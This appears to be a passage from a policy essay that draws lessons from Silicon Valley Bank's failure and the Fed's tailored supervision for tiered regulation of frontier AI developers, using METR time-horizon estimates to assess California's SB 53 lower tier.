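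The third argument for relief is that examiners' time is limited. An AI office with 60 examiners could assign 20 to each of three leading developers or two to each of thirty. The San Francisco Fed planned a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank in 2021. According to American Banker, Michelle Bowman has said that the Fed was "distracted" by issues not directly linked to material financial risk. Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026) reports that a Fed review of open findings at banks found that many concerned "procedural or documentation deficiencies". Starling Insights belongs to the firm that Bowman hired to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Still, only one of the bank's 31 open findings was about interest rates. Cutting paperwork could therefore improve oversight if officials spend the time saved on larger dangers.

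### Keep the reports that reveal growing risk

Under the old rules, the bank's parent would have started sending the Fed its detailed stress-test data in 2018, according to the Federal Reserve. It started in 2021, and began filing monthly liquidity reports in January 2022, after it had bought most of its long-dated bonds.

The bank's size also affected which data officials discussed. In August 2022 Fed officials reviewed the results of a capital examination of several large banks, including their unrealised gains and losses on bonds. The Federal Reserve reported that the examination did not cover Silicon Valley Bank's parent because of its size. The bank's losses were already large that August.

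The Fed, however, had plenty of information and didn't use it. The bank published its bond losses, and examiners had its liquidity reports for more than a year before the run. Reports can also give false comfort, since the bank would have passed the full stable funding ratio, which compares long-term funding with assets. The case is therefore strong evidence that lighter rules delayed useful data, but weak evidence that earlier data would have changed what supervisors did.

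Reporting matters more in AI than in banking because AI labs have no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet for outsiders to read. A small lab could tell officials how much computing power its largest training run used, what its own tests of dangerous abilities found, and whether anyone had stolen its model weights. The lab already has these facts, so reporting them should take days of work, not months. Officials would still have to interpret the data, which can be difficult. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even to researchers who had seen it.

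### Start stricter duties at the crossing, or before it

The four-quarter average assets of SVB's parent passed $100 billion in June 2021. A bank that crosses that threshold by 30 September becomes subject to the Fed's stress-test rules on 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, so the rules applied to SVB's parent from 2023. But the Fed tests Category IV banks only in even years, so the first test would have been in 2024. The Fed would have told the bank its new capital buffer by 30 June 2024, and the buffer would have taken effect that October.

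If the bank had crossed the threshold by the end of September 2020, nine months earlier than it did, its first stress test would have come in 2022, two years sooner. That difference came from the calendar and had nothing to do with the bank's risk, and its managers could not have planned for it.

A phase-in gives a firm time to hire people and build data systems, and it weakens the incentive to stop growing just below the threshold. An earlier stress test might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank, since the Fed's scenarios for 2020 to 2022 mostly assumed low or falling interest rates. The length of the delay doesn't prove that it caused the bank's failure.

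A lab can often prepare before it crosses a regulatory threshold, because it has to rent or buy chips months ahead of a large training run and so knows roughly how much computing power it will use. A law could require a basic framework before such a run begins, and fuller duties once the lab's revenue over the last four quarters passes the revenue threshold. Michael Barr planned something similar for banks. According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, he wanted supervision to intensify at the right pace as a bank grew, and supervisors to watch for fast growth at banks of any size.

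### The bank's three-year delay at AI's pace

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The Fed would have finished Silicon Valley Bank's first stress test in June 2024, 36 months after June 2021. Suppose a lab enters a stricter tier when its best model can do four-hour tasks, and the first outside test also comes 36 months later. If its models improved at METR's estimated pace, the length of the tasks they could do would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. The evaluators would be testing a model that could do 4,096-hour tasks, about two years of full-time work for one person.

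The same calculation works for shorter delays:

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank enters Category IV to its first scheduled stress test | 36 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| Bank enters Category IV to its failure | 20 | 5.6 | about 47 times |
| Supervisors draft the bank's enforcement agreement | 7 | 1.9 | almost 4 times |
| Fast-growing lab passes $500 million in revenue to its first upper-tier duties in California | 8 | 2.2 | almost 5 times |

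The last row uses the invented lab from earlier, which earns $10 million in January 2027 and grows 15% a month. Its revenue over the previous twelve months passes $500 million at the end of April 2028, but California counts revenue by calendar year, so the lab's duties there start in January 2029.

The thousandfold figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth between about 550 and 2,200 times. With the older long-run estimate of six to seven months, growth would be 35 to 64 times.

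Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. In a January note published by METR (2026), a main developer of the method called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because real projects of that length usually involve working with other people. Even if progress stopped after the first year, the lab's models would handle tasks ten times as long as they could when the lab entered the tier, so a delay that was long for a bank would be much worse for a lab.

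### What task length doesn't show about danger

A longer time horizon does not mean a proportionate increase in danger. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually grade the answers. The cybersecurity tasks have some bearing on possible harm, but the horizon does not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also leaves out the developer's safeguards, the security of the model's weights and the intentions of its users.

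Results vary widely by type of work. The January note reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, they judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

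Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose more steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, so each doubling should be a fairly similar step for a lab that starts at four hours.

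A 50% success rate is too low for a company that needs reliable work, but it might be good enough for a criminal who can try again after each failure. Retrying helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, in which case ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying helps only with the rest.

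The trend also describes the strongest public models, not those of lower-tier developers. A small lab might improve more slowly because it has fewer chips, or faster because it is copying methods that already work. The measure helps officials judge how quickly a safety assessment goes out of date, but they would still need tests of specific dangerous abilities to decide which tier a lab belongs in.

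### Sort firms by how harm would spread

Silicon Valley Bank's failure alarmed depositors at many other banks. According to Zahn, Barr concluded that trouble can spread from a firm that is neither extremely large nor highly connected to others. The rules sorted large banks mainly by size, so Silicon Valley Bank was in the most lightly regulated group even though its depositors made it one of the most fragile.

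Suppose lab A earns $600 million a year and keeps a well-guarded model on its own computers. Lab B earns $80 million and lets anyone download its model. If both models would be equally useful to a criminal, lab B's is more dangerous, because nobody can switch off the copies. California places the stricter duties on lab A. A rule based on how harm spreads would set duties according to whether people can download the model, how well the developer protects its weights, and how many other companies' products depend on it.

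The way harm spreads is much easier to identify after a crisis than before one. The 2019 banking rules already used short-term wholesale funding as a warning sign of runs, but Silicon Valley Bank's unstable money was mostly ordinary business deposits. AI lawmakers could also choose a plausible measure and miss the one that matters. Each added measure also gives companies another number to manage. The case is strong evidence that size alone is not enough to decide which developers get lighter rules, but it offers little help in choosing what to use instead for AI.

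Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying a few duties to every frontier developer, whatever its tier. If all of them had to protect their model weights to a basic standard, putting one in the wrong tier would do less damage. The standard would cost a small lab money, but so would the theft of its weights, which are its most valuable asset.

### Make someone responsible for bringing duties back

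The 2018 law let the Fed restore any enhanced standard for a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The Fed used this power in 2019 to keep some rules for the whole category, but did not use it to tighten the rules for Silicon Valley Bank as its condition got worse. In its 2023 review, the Fed proposed reforms it could carry out under its existing authority, which suggests that a lack of legal power was not the main obstacle.

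On 14 February 2023, staff told the Board that the bank was an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The reviewers could not tell how this kind of analysis had affected the examiners' work. The 2019 rules did not require anyone to answer such a warning by a particular date.

An AI law could name one official who must decide, within 30 days of a serious warning, whether to move a developer to the stricter tier. The official would have to publish the reasons for either decision. The deadline would need to start from an early warning. A 30-day deadline starting from the February 2023 briefing would have ended on 16 March, six days after the bank failed, while one starting from the San Francisco team's warning to senior officials on 1 December 2022 would have ended that same month.

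There are serious objections to this power. Developers want predictable rules, and a government could use the power to punish a lab it disliked. An official with a deadline may also refuse automatically because the evidence is incomplete, or agree automatically to avoid blame. A right of appeal and published reasons would help more against misuse of the power than against automatic decisions. The bank's record is good evidence that a power nobody has to use may go unused, but it comes from one institution with a long habit of caution, and we can only guess whether deadlines would have broken that habit.

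### Separate lighter rules from lighter supervision

Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and the Federal Reserve Board then separately chose to raise the threshold for its large-bank supervisory group. Each decision had its own drawbacks, and the second made it harder for examiners to notice if the first had been a mistake.

Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank mattered whatever its tier. According to the Federal Reserve, examiners concluded in November 2021 that all six problems they had found in the bank's liquidity planning were "foundational", not just failures to prepare for the stricter standards to come. A closer examination in 2019 could have looked for the same kind of weakness without any new rule.

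Barr and Bowman disagree about tailoring, but both say that supervision failed. In June 2023, Bowman argued that supervision is preferable to higher capital requirements, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. Their agreement that supervision failed, together with the dates on record, makes the separation of rules from supervision the best-supported of the six lessons.

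Supervision also has weaknesses. Without a written rule, examiners have no clear breach to cite. A lab might also complain, with some reason, that supervisors were imposing standards that lawmakers had decided not to impose. And no government can keep a full team at every small lab.

Random inspections would take less time. If an office inspected three of 15 lower-tier labs each year, chosen by lottery, a lab that stayed in the tier for three years would have about an even chance of being inspected at least once. Inspectors could check whether the lab's reports were true and whether it secured its weights, without judging every decision it made. Banks get far more scrutiny than this, but the inspections would still give labs a reason to report honestly.

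### Say in advance what would prove the tier wrong

Fed staff justified dropping the liquidity ratio in 2019 by describing the affected banks as mostly funded by stable deposits. Officials could have checked that description every quarter. By the end of 2021, nearly 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. If the Fed had promised in 2019 to reconsider the category whenever any bank in it had more than two-thirds of its deposits uninsured, it would have had to reconsider it before interest rates rose.

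In late 2026, people are still arguing about whether looser rules were to blame for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Fed's reviewers admitted that it is difficult to tell from one event how much responsibility belongs to managers, rules, supervisors and the economy. If officials decide how they will judge a rule change before they make it, they can't choose the evidence that suits them afterwards.

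But they may choose the wrong test. A threshold for uninsured deposits looks obvious now because everyone knows how the bank failed. A single failure also doesn't prove that a tier is wrong, since a rule strict enough to prevent every failure would cost too much. This lesson has the weakest support of the six because the case shows only what happened without such a test.

Lawmakers could commit to reviewing the boundary between AI tiers if a lower-tier model matched, within six months, the test result that had led a large developer to add new safeguards. They could also review it if a lower-tier lab had a serious accident that a safety framework would have required it to prepare for. The first condition works only if small labs still have to report their test results.

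### Does California's lower tier follow the lessons?

The table compares the lower tier of California's SB 53 with the six lessons.

| Lesson | What the law does for the lower tier | Does it follow the lesson? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep revealing reports | Requires basic facts about each model and reports of critical incidents, but no test results, and generally no report of stolen weights unless someone is hurt | Partly |
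| Start duties at the crossing | Applies upper-tier duties from the January after a year with revenue above $500 million | Partly |
| Sort by how harm spreads | Uses computing power to decide which developers it covers, but only revenue to divide them into tiers | No |
| Make someone responsible for bringing duties back | Lets the Department of Technology recommend a new definition, which only the legislature can adopt | No |
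| Separate rules from supervision | Provides no examiners for either tier | No |
| Say what would prove the tier wrong | Requires a yearly review of the definitions, without naming the evidence that would change them | Partly |

Incident reporting is the most valuable requirement in the lower tier, but the law has no fine to enforce it. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, reported to supervisors who could at least have punished it for false reports.

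California does much better on timing than the banking rules did. A growing developer waits at most about a year for the stricter rules to apply, compared with three years for Silicon Valley Bank's first stress test. Measuring revenue over the last four quarters, and checking it every quarter, would shorten the wait to a few months with little added burden.

The most serious gap is that no one can move a developer into a higher tier. California's legislature expected the boundary to need changing, but left that to a process that could take a year or more. METR's measure would grow about tenfold in that time. The state could give an official the power to move a single developer up, with a deadline and a right of appeal, without changing any other small lab's duties.

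A smaller improvement needs no new law. The Department of Technology could use its first review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027, to list the test results, incidents or growth rates that would lead it to recommend a different boundary. It could then report every year on whether any of these had occurred.
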